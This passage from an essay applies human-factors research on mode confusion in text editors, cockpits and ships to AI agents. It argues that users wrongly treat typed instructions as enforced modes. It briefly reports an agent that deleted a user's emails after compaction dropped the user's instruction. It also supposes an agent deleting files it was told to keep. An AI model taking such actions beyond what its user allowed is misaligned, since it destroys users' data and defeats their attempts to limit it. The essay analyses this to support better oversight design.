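# Mode confusion and AI agents: what human-automation research predicts when users think an instruction has changed how an agent operates

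## Modes, mental models and what an instruction to an agent does

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode a machine is in, or about what that mode does. A mode is a state that determines how a system responds to a given input or situation. For example, a car responds differently to the accelerator in reverse than in first gear. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described the problem in text editors around 1980 and later found it in aircraft cockpits, where it has contributed to fatal crashes. It now matters for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Someone who types "ask before you act" to an agent may believe that this has switched it into a different mode, as pressing a button does with an autopilot, but often the instruction has only added a sentence to the text the model reads.

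How well research on pilots predicts the errors of agent users depends on what the two situations have in common. A text editor is the simplest machine that shows the problem of mode confusion.

### One key in two modes

In vi, a text editor notorious for mode confusion, the l key moves the cursor one character to the right in navigation mode and types the letter l in insert mode. Pressing i switches the editor to insert mode, and pressing escape returns it to navigation mode. If a user types a word, forgets to press escape, and then presses l three times to move along the line, the editor adds "lll" to the document. The user pressed the keys they meant to press, and those keys would have worked in navigation mode, but the editor was still in insert mode.

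A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. The definition goes back to the cognitive psychologist Donald Norman, whose *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) sorted roughly 1,000 incidents in which people did something they had not meant to do, 200 of them from his own collection. Most of his mode errors involved computers, though one person answered a ringing office phone by shouting "Come in" into it. In one experimental editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while the system was in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

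Norman classified mode errors as slips. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) had separated slips, where a person carries out an intention wrongly, from mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong, and his 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, kept this definition of a slip. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, found the classification awkward because a person who makes a mode error has also misjudged the situation, and they concluded that the error has elements of both. The distinction matters more for agents than it did for text editors. A vi user who slips knows that insert mode exists and sees the stray letters at once. A person who thinks that a typed sentence has put an agent into a safe mode may be wrong about which modes the product has, and typing more carefully will not correct that belief.

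Norman inferred in 1983 that mode errors call for better feedback and that the state of the system should be plainly available to the user, according to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, 1992) compared two kinds of feedback in a text editor. Twelve vi experts and twelve novices inserted the string "errorerror" after every capitalised word in a text, while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds with a beep and a small task. In some conditions they switched modes with the i and escape keys, and in others they held down a foot pedal for as long as they wanted to insert text. The researchers tested each method both with a screen that turned dark pink in insert mode and with one that stayed white.

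Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. The method of switching accounted for 15.6% of the variance in errors and the screen colour for 4.8%, on the more inclusive of two ways of counting. The pedal also helped people get back to work faster after an interruption, while the pink screen had no detectable effect on this. Experts in vi made more errors than novices on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed gave them more information about the mode than one that latched in place. Sellen and her co-authors concluded that people lose track of a mode less often when they hold it in place themselves than when the system holds it for them.

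Unlike with the pedal, the user types an instruction to an agent once, then attention moves on, and nothing in the user's body or on the screen keeps a record of it. Many of the vi experts also habitually hit escape "to make sure", because an extra escape only causes a beep and guarantees navigation mode. A nervous user can repeat an instruction to an agent for the same reason. Repeating it may well help, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will operate as instructed.

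### From a goal to a result and back

Explaining where such errors arise requires an account of what happens between wanting something and finding out whether one got it. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) began by observing that people think of their goals in terms ("a warmer bath") that differ from a machine's states and controls (two taps). He described this discrepancy as two gulfs.

The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions the system offers for getting it. The user crosses it in four steps, which are forming an intention, planning a sequence of actions, carrying it out, and making contact with the machine's input devices. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the system's actual state and what the user can tell about it. The user crosses it by perceiving what the system displays, interpreting that in terms relevant to the goal, and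 comparing the interpretation with the goal. Norman called this an approximate theory and warned that people do not always go through the stages or take them in order.

In the vi case, the user crossed the gulf of execution without difficulty. They intended to move right, typed l three times, and the editor registered the keys. The failure came earlier, in evaluation, when the user did not notice which mode the editor was in and so acted on a false assumption about it.

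Norman's own refrigerator shows what happens when evaluation is slow. Its two controls, labelled for the freezer and fresh-food compartments, each affected both temperatures, though anyone would assume from the labels that each affected only one. According to the instruction plate, the temperatures needed 24 hours to stabilise, and Norman complained that by then one no longer remembers what one did. He suspected that the refrigerator had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat. He thought the task would have been much easier if the manufacturer had explained on the plate that one control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

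That explanation would have given him a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict it. People use mental models to fill in whatever the display leaves out. They guess which control will have the effect they want, and after using it, they interpret what they see. If the display is detailed and quick, they will soon correct a bad model. If it is poor or slow, they rely almost entirely on the model, which may stay wrong for a long time.

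A mental model can also stay wrong because the display misleads. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open while its indicator on the control panel showed it closed. As Norman explained in his 1980 report, the indicator monitored the signal that commanded the valve to close, not the valve itself, so the operators had good reason to believe the valve was closed. A high temperature reading might have made them doubt this, but it was also consistent with a small leak they already knew about, and the gauge that might have changed their minds was behind a seven-foot panel.

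In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) adapted Norman's two gulfs to language models by adding another. A person writing a prompt has to envision what the task should be, how to instruct the model and what to expect back. They attributed much of the difficulty to the step from goal to intention, which in their view Norman's gulfs don't describe fully enough.

### Supervising a machine that changes its own mode

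In vi, the mode changes only when the user presses a key, but an automated system can also change mode on its own. As early as 1980, Norman wrote that operators were becoming more like managers than skilled handlers of controls, and the change brought new kinds of error.

Some older forms of mode error persisted with automation. Woods and colleagues report that in the 1992 Strasbourg air crash, the pilot appears to have entered the digits 33, intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The automation was in a different descent mode, in which 33 meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. As in the vi error, the same input had a different result in a different mode.

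In the Bangalore crash of 1990, the pilot put the automation into a mode called OPEN DESCENT without realising it. In that mode the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of by changing engine thrust, and with the engines at idle it could not hold both its speed and its approach path. Woods and colleagues counted at least five ways into the mode, three of which involve no explicit selection of it. One of those three probably triggered the mode that day. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had entered earlier, which put the automation into a temporary state for capturing that altitude. In that state, dialling in a lower altitude also switches on OPEN DESCENT. A pilot who did not know about the temporary state had no reason to expect a mode change and so, perhaps, no reason to look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before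 impact.

An aircraft's modes can change as a side effect of some other input, or with no input at all, as when the aircraft reaches a preset target or a protective function prevents an unsafe speed. Pilots also have to distinguish an armed mode, which waits for a condition before taking over, from an engaged mode, which is in control now. Mode awareness therefore means knowing not just the current mode's label but also what the mode does and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, put much of the blame for mode confusion on designers who add modes without giving people the means to keep track of them.

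Autonomy also lets an operator err by doing nothing. With a simple device, an error occurs only if the operator acts. A mode that can fly a long stretch of a route unaided will carry out the wrong plan as smoothly as the right one, and the operator's error is failing to intervene.

An automation surprise occurs when an operator notices the automation doing something unexpected or failing to do something expected. Pilots in these moments ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when it flies straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. Woods and Sarter argued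 that the risk is greatest when three conditions combine: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, users have gaps in their mental models, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They based this pattern on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and did not estimate how often surprises happen. AI agents meet the first condition by design, while the other two depend on the product and the person.

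### How an agent reads an instruction

An agent consists of a language model and ordinary software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open or change a file by itself. The software assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the user's messages and the results of earlier steps. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list the files in a folder or run a command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the input and gives the full text to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a call, which may take two rounds or several hundred.

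The model keeps no other record of the conversation between rounds, so this text must contain everything the model needs to take into account. The text must also fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can process at one time. An instruction enters the loop as part of that text. It may be in the developer's standing instructions, in a file that the software loads at the start, or in a message the user typed an hour ago. The model should follow the instruction, and developers train their models to do so. The models mostly do, but nothing forces them to, and no step in the loop described above checks a tool call against the instruction before the software runs the call.

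An instruction resembles a mode in that it changes what an agent does. But a mode determines what a system does with an input, while an instruction only makes some actions more likely and others less. How much more likely depends on everything else in the text, much as each temperature in Norman's refrigerator depended on both controls. Suppose an agent follows "ask before you act" on 99 occasions out of 100. On those 99 occasions it behaves just as it would if it had a real ask-first mode. A user who watches it for a week will reasonably conclude that it has one, and every success will strengthen a mental model that will eventually fail. If the agent disobeyed more often, the user would discover the mistake sooner.

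The form of the interface encourages the same conclusion. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) contrasted interfaces in which people handle objects on a screen with conversational interfaces, in which language stands between the user and a world the user cannot see. They pointed out that people in a conversation can refer to what someone has said but cannot operate on it. An instruction typed forty messages ago has no visible position that a user can check and reverse, as a switch on the screen does. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early graphical workstation, Johnson and Roberts observed that natural-language interfaces lead people to think of a system as an assistant, agent or coworker, and less as a tool. People who think of an agent this way may expect it to remember that it agreed not to delete anything, as a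 competent coworker usually would.

An agent's acknowledgement of an instruction is easy to misread. A reply such as "Understood, I won't delete anything" comes from the same process that produces the rest of the agent's text. It is good evidence that the agent received the instruction, but weak evidence of what the agent will do in round 200. The indicator light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness, because it showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position. A better instrument could have measured that position, but an agent has no equivalent to measure.

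### "Do not delete anything", implemented twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up a project folder and adds "do not delete anything". If this restriction is an instruction, it goes into the context window with the rest of the request. The model lists the files, moves some of them, and finds a directory of old temporary output. It may leave the directory alone, or it may produce a call that deletes it, perhaps because "tidy up" weighed more heavily at that point or because the model treated "anything" as not covering temporary output. If the model produces the call, the software runs it and the files are deleted.

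The other way is an enforced setting, a limit that software outside the model applies whatever the model decides. For example, the user or an administrator can run the agent under an account that has no right to delete files in that folder. The model can still produce the same call for the same bad reasons, but the operating system blocks it, the files remain, and an error message goes into the context window. Some products bundle such limits into permission modes, settings that determine which actions the agent may take, which need approval and which the software blocks.

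The enforced setting does not do exactly what the sentence asks, because someone has to translate "anything" into operations that a computer can check, which is the gulf of execution again. On Unix-like systems, for instance, marking a file read-only does not prevent a program from deleting it, because deletion requires write permission on the folder, not on the file. A rule that blocks the delete command will not catch a script that deletes files by another route, or a command that overwrites a file with an empty one. A model that reads the sentence can take account of its purpose, and may recognise that emptying a file amounts to deleting it. The setting will also block deletions that do no harm, such as the removal of a scratch file that the agent made a minute earlier. There are good reasons to use both, but the instruction cannot provide an assurance that holds when the model gets it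 wrong.

### Three ways a belief about a mode can be false

Users can have quite different reasons for mistakenly thinking an agent is in a safe mode.

In the simplest case, the mode never existed. Suppose a user tells an agent that the team is in a code freeze, meaning that nobody may change the software for now, but the product has no freeze setting. The message may influence the model, but the user's belief that the agent is in a freeze mode cannot be correct. The classic cockpit research is of little help here because the modes that pilots confuse are normally real.

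Sometimes *the mode existed but was not engaged*. A vi user makes this mistake by typing a word without first pressing i, and Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator made it by entering a target without engaging the mode that would have acted on it. With an agent, it happens when a product has a read-only setting and the user asks for it in the chat instead of switching it on.

Alternatively, *the mode was in force and lapsed*, so the user was right at first. An aircraft can drop out of a mode when it meets a condition the pilot has forgotten about. A permission setting may apply to only one session. An instruction can lapse in a looser sense, in that it shaped the agent's behaviour until it left the context window. This can happen through compaction, in which the software replaces earlier conversation with a summary when the window fills up. A user of the agent OpenClaw gave this explanation after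 the agent deleted emails.

One incident can involve more than one of these. A person who treats a typed instruction as a lock is mistaken from the start, because the instruction only influences the model. If compaction then removes the instruction, the person loses that weaker protection as well. The two problems need different fixes. Preserving the instruction through compaction would keep its influence on the model but still leave the user without a lock. An indicator helps when a real mode is switched off, and a warning at the moment of change helps when a mode lapses. When no mode exists, an indicator has nothing to show, so the designer has to build the mode or make clear that there isn't one.

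## Pilots who entered a target but did not engage the mode

On a Boeing 737-300's autopilot, the pilot first enters a target, such as a heading or an altitude, and then engages a mode that flies the aircraft towards it. If the pilot skips the second step, the display shows the new target but the aircraft continues as before.

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe airline pilots in a simulator who entered a target but did not engage the mode. Five of the six pilots finishing their training on the 737-300 made this error, nine times in total. Two of the 14 pilots who already flew the aircraft for an airline made it once each. Among cockpit errors, this is probably the closest to typing "we are in a code freeze" to an agent and assuming that the agent is now frozen. In both cases, the person has stated what they want and thinks that stating it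 has put the machine into the mode that will do it.

The pilots had some advantages over the agent user. The mode they wanted existed, its button was within reach, and they soon had a sign that the mode was not engaged, because the aircraft did not turn or climb. If an agent usually respects the freeze, its user has no such sign until the agent edits a file.

### An hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco

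The 737-300 has two places for entering targets. The pilot uses a knob on the mode control panel to set a single heading, altitude, speed or rate of climb, and presses a button there to engage a matching mode. The pilot programs a whole route on the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen. Lateral navigation mode follows the route's turns, and vertical navigation mode follows its climbs and descents. The buttons for both modes are on the mode control panel, away from the keyboard.

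Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots fly the route one at a time on a trainer that airlines use to teach this system. The trainer had the aircraft's instruments but did not move. An instructor sat in the other seat and played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer behind them filled in a sheet listing the ways each event might go. The experienced pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The trainees had none, though they averaged more than 5,000 hours in other aircraft.

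The researchers had surveyed airline pilots and sat in on training sessions to find out where people lost track of the automation. They wrote those situations into the flight so that every pilot would face them. In quiet stretches they also asked pilots how they would handle events there was no time to simulate.

The pilots had instructions to work as they would on an ordinary airline flight and not to hurry, so they were under no unusual pressure. Fewer than six of the 20 had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. An examiner who tested only those tasks would have concluded that nearly everyone understood the system.

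### Eleven missing steps

In seven of the 11 omissions, the pilot made all the necessary entries but activated no mode. In the other four, the pilot first used a simple panel mode, such as one that flies a selected heading, to get the aircraft moving towards the target. The pilot then typed the new data into the control display unit but forgot to switch to the mode that would have used them. These four omissions may have been harder to notice because the aircraft was already going roughly the right way.

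Ten of the 11 omissions involved lateral or vertical navigation, the two modes for which pilots type the target in one place and press the button in another. Sarter and Woods suggested that this distance might be the reason. That is plausible, since pilots may feel they are done once they finish typing, but the researchers didn't test it by moving the button. They also didn't report how often pilots engaged each mode correctly, so we can't rule out that the panel modes produced fewer omissions simply because pilots had fewer chances to forget them.

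Elsewhere in their report, Sarter and Woods gave a different explanation. Some pilots were surprised that the aircraft did not respond and could not work out why. They thought these pilots were communicating with the automation as they would with a colleague. A human crew member who hears a new altitude understands that the captain wants to fly to it and knows how to do so, but the automation needs a separate command to get there.

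These explanations call for different remedies. If the pilots knew about the second step but forgot it, a button next to the keyboard or a light that flashes when a target has no mode might have reminded them. If they thought that entering the target was the command, they needed to learn that there was a second step. The experienced pilots' better record fits either explanation, because practice both builds the habit and corrects the belief. Agent users whose product has no freeze mode cannot have forgotten to engage it, so a mistaken belief is the only possible explanation for them.

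### An approach mode that stayed level

Engaging the right mode was not always enough. Near San Francisco, the instructor cleared the pilots to use the automatic approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway. The pilots first had to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel, or the aircraft would hold the altitude already set there. Eight of the 20 engaged the mode without lowering that altitude and were surprised when the descent did not begin. These eight were five of the 14 pilots experienced on the aircraft and three of the six trainees, but with groups this small the difference means little.

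These eight pilots knew which mode they had selected but were wrong about what it would do, so a label showing the mode's name would not have corrected them.

An airline crew described something similar in the survey that preceded the experiment. Air traffic control had told them to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but they did not change the planned figure in the control display unit. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent would begin, the aircraft stayed level, even though the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were past that point and their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. In all, nine pilots in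 the survey reported that vertical navigation had failed to start a descent.

### Stopping at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon it at 40 knots. On the 737-300, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers by itself. Below 64 knots, it moves them to takeoff thrust and pushes them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. From 64 knots on, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who stops at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle, or the engines may return to takeoff thrust while the aircraft is braking.

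Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not at first mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake manually. When the researchers asked specifically about the autothrottle, three realised they had missed that step, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case. Only four of the 20 had said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of these was following standard procedure without knowing what would happen otherwise.

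The pilots were answering a question rather than flying, so the result does not prove that 16 of them would have let the engines power up. Some might have felt the levers move and held them. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to advance has no reason to guard against it. They also found that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff, while another three understood it but still answered wrongly because they did not use what they knew.

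Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite when asked but do not recall when they need them. It is a reason to be careful with the usual remedy of telling people more, because a person can know that language models sometimes ignore instructions and still not think of it while typing one.

### A signal that vanished

During the final approach, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle. The glideslope pointer and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display. The only warning flag appeared on a standby instrument, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate.

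Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. At a typical descent rate of about 700 feet a minute, an aircraft at 3,000 feet would reach the ground in about four minutes. The researchers did not time each pilot, so the delay is an observer's estimate, and they did not say how many pilots were this slow. They still concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault. A pilot has to remember that the missing symbol should be there, whereas a new one can attract attention.

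Only about half the pilots could say what losing the signal at that height would do, and just 15% knew that the effects were different below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect.

When an instruction drops out of an agent's context window, the user can have even fewer cues than the pilots had. The pilots' display showed a gap where the pointer had been, but a chat may still show the instruction after the agent can no longer read it.

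### Why the pilots did not know about the gaps

During the debriefing, one pilot said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that such comments pointed to miscalibration, meaning overconfidence in one's own understanding. The pilots had more problems in the simulator, and more serious ones, than Sarter and Woods had expected from earlier surveys, particularly among those with airline experience on the aircraft.

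That comparison is only suggestive, and Sarter and Woods claimed only "some indication" of overconfidence. In one of the surveys, published by Earl Wiener in 1989, about 20% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Those pilots were rating a general statement, while the simulator pilots were a different group, flying a different aircraft, who had to deal with events chosen to expose gaps. A stricter test would ask each pilot how sure they were of each answer and then check whether it was right.

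They did explain convincingly how it could happen, though. The 737-300 offers at least five ways of changing altitude, and a pilot can manage with a few of them. When the control display unit becomes too complicated, pilots "escape" to the mode control panel, whose modes mostly do one thing and then need another command. This is often good airmanship. At low altitude, where looking down to type is risky, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used a panel mode to join an assigned radio course, while five of the six trainees preferred lateral navigation. But pilots who avoid features they find confusing don't discover what they have misunderstood about them.

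Situations that would reveal a mistaken belief are also rare. A pilot who believes that the thrust levers always stay where they are set will have no trouble on any takeoff that goes ahead, or on one abandoned above 64 knots. Each normal takeoff seems to confirm the belief, although it would have gone just as well if the pilot had believed the opposite. The more reliably the automation handles routine flights, the fewer chances a pilot has to discover the mistake.

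Airline experience corrected some misunderstandings but not others. For example, the researchers asked what would happen if the pilot selected too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The aircraft will leave that mode to protect its airspeed, but all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots answered incorrectly. Studies of agent users would be needed to show whether they are overconfident in the same way.

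### Modes that changed without a command

That switch out of vertical speed mode was also the most common one in the 28 survey reports about mode changes the pilot had not commanded. When the airspeed strays too far from its target, the automation changes to a mode called level change, and the rate of climb or descent can then change dramatically without anyone touching the controls.

Pilots cannot watch the mode display constantly, so they have to predict when a mode will change and look then. Sarter and Woods recognised that monitoring therefore depends on the pilot's mental model. A pilot who does not expect a change does not look for it and, if the display is weak, misses the event that would have corrected the model. This may have happened at Bangalore.

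Other changes are hard for even a well-informed pilot to predict. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, describes several from a confidential NASA reporting system. In one, a Boeing 737-700 was turning onto an assigned heading when it hit another aircraft's wake, and the autopilot switched to a mode that did not track the heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them. In another, the first officer of a DC-9 at 34,000 feet accidentally turned off altitude hold while cleaning the autopilot controls with a wet wipe, and the aircraft began to climb. Light turbulence masked the slow climb until an altitude alert sounded.

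Rosenkrans describes a 1995 experiment that tested this more systematically. Researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilot, and the display announced each change in the normal way. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path. The sample was small, but the result is lopsided enough to show that people can miss a correct announcement.

The fault lies partly with the design of the system, not only with what pilots have learned. Engineers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins built a simplified mathematical model of a regional jet's flight guidance system and used software to search its possible states. Rosenkrans reported that they found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and cases where it gave no feedback about the current mode. A pilot surprised by such a system might have understood it as well as its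 displays allowed.

### What an eye tracker recorded

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not understood it. To tell these apart, researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the experiment before the team had analysed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the 747-400, each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the second pilot.

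The flight was eventful but plausible. Air traffic control changed the runway, the altitude restrictions and the route, which forced the pilots to leave automatic modes and re-enter them. The plan also included three artificial changes to the mode display to see whether the pilots noticed: two to the climb and descent mode and one to the autothrottle mode. Near the end, the glideslope disappeared, as it had in the 737-300 study. After landing, the pilots took a test of how they thought the automation worked.

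Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed mode changes that the automation made by itself. Dividing attention this way is reasonable if the modes nearly always do what pilots expect, because the aircraft's safety depends on its speed and altitude. It also helps explain why crews usually discover a wrong mode from the aircraft's behaviour.

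*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, a later paper by Mumaw and Billman, describes the most revealing event, in which the aircraft was in the wrong mode during the cruise. The experimenters had put it into a version of vertical navigation that holds the current altitude, so it would not descend at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the correct version before then. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed at its altitude.

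A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who did not look at it, but the nine who had already seen it would still not have known what it meant.

Some of the nine may also never have registered the label. Mumaw and Billman pointed out that an eye tracker records where a person looks, not what they are thinking about. A pilot can stare at a display while listening to a complicated radio message or planning a holiday. People also overlook things they do not expect, even when looking straight at them. Mumaw and Billman regarded the pilot's control actions as perhaps the best evidence of awareness, and recommended also asking pilots what they understood. By that standard, a user who has read a banner naming an agent's permission mode has not yet shown that they know what the mode permits.

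### The limits of a better display

Aircraft designers had already tried to make mode changes more conspicuous. Boeing displays briefly show a green box around a mode that has just changed. But Boeing researchers wrote in 2004, in a passage that Rosenkrans quoted, that pilots failed to detect 30–40 percent of these changes. That figure does not distinguish harmless misses from dangerous ones, and a pilot who expected a change may have had little need to see the box. The rate is still high for a display meant to tell pilots what the automation is doing.

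US guidance for new aircraft also recommends highlighting an armed mode when it engages, by boxing or flashing it for a short time, such as ten seconds. It suggests a sound when the autopilot nears its limits, so that the pilot can take over before the autopilot disconnects by itself. These cues should help with changes that pilots do not see, but less with labels that they see and misread.

Boeing designers also sketched a more radical solution that reduced a typical airliner's modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement from about 25 to seven. It replaced names that pilots have to interpret with descriptions of what the aircraft is doing, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". The nine 747-400 pilots who looked at the wrong mode might have understood a label showing that the aircraft would stay level. Rosenkrans gave no test results for the design, so it is unclear whether it reduces errors.

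In 1993, Sarter and Woods's first recommendation was to make modes fewer and simpler, though they acknowledged that customers with different needs push designers to add more. They also proposed displays that show what the automation has done and will do next, and signals that use sound or touch, because pilots already have a lot to look at.

They were less keen on having the machine stop people from making errors. To block a wrong command, the software has to identify what the operator intends. Otherwise it may question almost every action and interrupt at the wrong times. They objected similarly to requiring every crew member, human or machine, to agree to each input before it takes effect, because checking every step gives people back some of the work that automation is supposed to remove. Designers of agents face the same problem when they decide how often an agent should ask for approval.

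Research on how pilots watch their displays has not settled these questions. For the US Federal Aviation Administration report *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) reviewed the eye-tracking literature and interviewed groups of pilots, trainers and designers. She found wide agreement that monitoring needs to improve, but limited data on how pilots do it. Existing guidance mostly describes the result airlines want, not how pilots should achieve it.

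### How often it happens on real flights

None of the simulator studies can show how often pilots lose track of a mode in normal service, because researchers chose the events to cause trouble. Surveys come closer. In Wiener's survey, about 55% of the Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them. That shows how many pilots the problem affects but not how often, since a pilot surprised every week and one surprised every other year could give the same answer.

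For their own survey, Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 (about 15%) replied. They asked for descriptions of particular incidents, so their counts reflect which problems pilots remember, not how often each occurs. Pilots reported problems with vertical navigation most often.

Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, summarised in Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, provides an estimate of the actual rate. The pilots experienced an average of two mode confusion events a year each, and vertical navigation was again the largest source. For a pilot on short routes, who may make several hundred flights a year, two events would be fewer than one per hundred flights. The news summary does not include the survey's definition of an event or explain how Field found the pilots, so the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

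Avi-Go also cited a 2013 Federal Aviation Administration report, which found that automation surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents it reviewed. Because those percentages cover only flights that had already gone wrong, they don't measure how many surprised crews corrected the problem and landed normally.

A self-reported rate could be too high or too low. Pilots with an incident to report are more likely to return a questionnaire, which would raise the rate. But pilots can't report confusion they never discovered, such as being wrong about the mode on a flight where it made no difference, and these missing cases would lower it.

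## Korean Air Lines 007 and the Royal Majesty

Pilots who report mode confusion in a survey noticed it and landed safely, but two other crews did not notice it in time. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 flew for more than five hours with its autopilot in a mode that ignored the planned route, until a Soviet fighter shot it down. In 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed what they took to be satellite positions for nearly a day and a half, and discovered the error only when the ship ran aground off Massachusetts. On the aircraft, the mode the crew wanted never took control. The ship navigated by satellite at first, as its officers intended, but stopped doing so within an hour of leaving port.

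### Heading mode and the capture condition

Flight 007 was a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul with a stop in Anchorage, Alaska. In heading mode, its autopilot held the compass direction the pilot had selected. Pilots use this mode when a controller gives them a direction to fly, or to go around bad weather. The wind can still push the aircraft sideways in this mode, and the autopilot does not steer it back to the route.

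In inertial navigation mode, the autopilot steered the aircraft along a route the crew had stored as a series of waypoints, allowing for the wind. The aircraft's three inertial navigation systems used motion sensors and a computer to track its position without any outside signal.

A pilot turned a switch from heading to inertial navigation, but the new mode took control only if the aircraft was west of the Anchorage radio beacon and within 7.5 miles of the line between two waypoints. (Both official reports use nautical miles, which are about 15% longer than land miles.) If the aircraft was farther away, the inertial mode armed, and the autopilot kept holding the old heading until the aircraft came within range. When the heading converges with the route, a pilot can conveniently turn the switch early and let the inertial mode take over on arrival. If the heading leads away from the route,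 the aircraft never comes within range, and the mode can stay armed for the rest of the flight.

The crew could have avoided the condition by turning the switch and also entering a new track from the aircraft's present position to Bethel, a beacon in western Alaska. The inertial mode would have engaged at once, because the aircraft would already have been on the new track.

### What the flight recorder settled

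The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, first investigated in 1983. It did not have the original recorder tapes and could do little more than list hypotheses. In December 1992 its Council decided to complete the investigation, and Russia handed over the recorders.

The crew engaged the autopilot about two minutes after take-off. A controller had just cleared the flight to go straight to Bethel "when able", and the aircraft turned to a magnetic heading of about 245 degrees, which it held until the attack.

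The heading was too steady for either a pilot steering by hand or an autopilot under inertial control. Inertial systems work from true north, and the angle between true and magnetic north changed by more than 30 degrees between Anchorage and Sakhalin, the island where the flight ended. An aircraft following the route would have kept adjusting its compass heading to allow for this and made small turns at the waypoints, but the recorder showed neither. The investigators also considered faults in the inertial systems and found it virtually impossible that any combination of them could have produced such a record. The evidence that the autopilot flew in heading mode throughout is therefore very strong.

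The investigators could not establish where the switch was set. The crew may have left it in heading mode, or they may have turned it to inertial navigation when the aircraft was already more than 7.5 miles from the route and flying away from it, so that the mode armed but never engaged. The heading record would look the same in both cases. The aircraft passed about 6 miles north of Cairn Mountain, the next beacon on its route, and 12 miles north of Bethel. Before Cairn Mountain, it should have been close enough to the route for inertial navigation to engage, so if the crew did turn the switch, they probably did so after passing Cairn Mountain.

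If the crew left the switch set to heading, they omitted a step, like the simulator pilots who entered a target but did not engage the mode. If they instead turned the switch too late, they performed the step but were wrong about its effect.

The investigators had only indirect evidence of what the crew believed. On the voice recorder, the pilots joked and talked about things unrelated to the flight, and one seemed bored, which would be odd if they were deliberately crossing prohibited airspace. From this and the absence of any reported problem, the investigators concluded that the crew did not know they were off course. That inference is strong, but no recording shows whether the pilots thought the inertial mode was engaged, thought it was about to engage, or had stopped thinking about it.

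### What the crew could have seen

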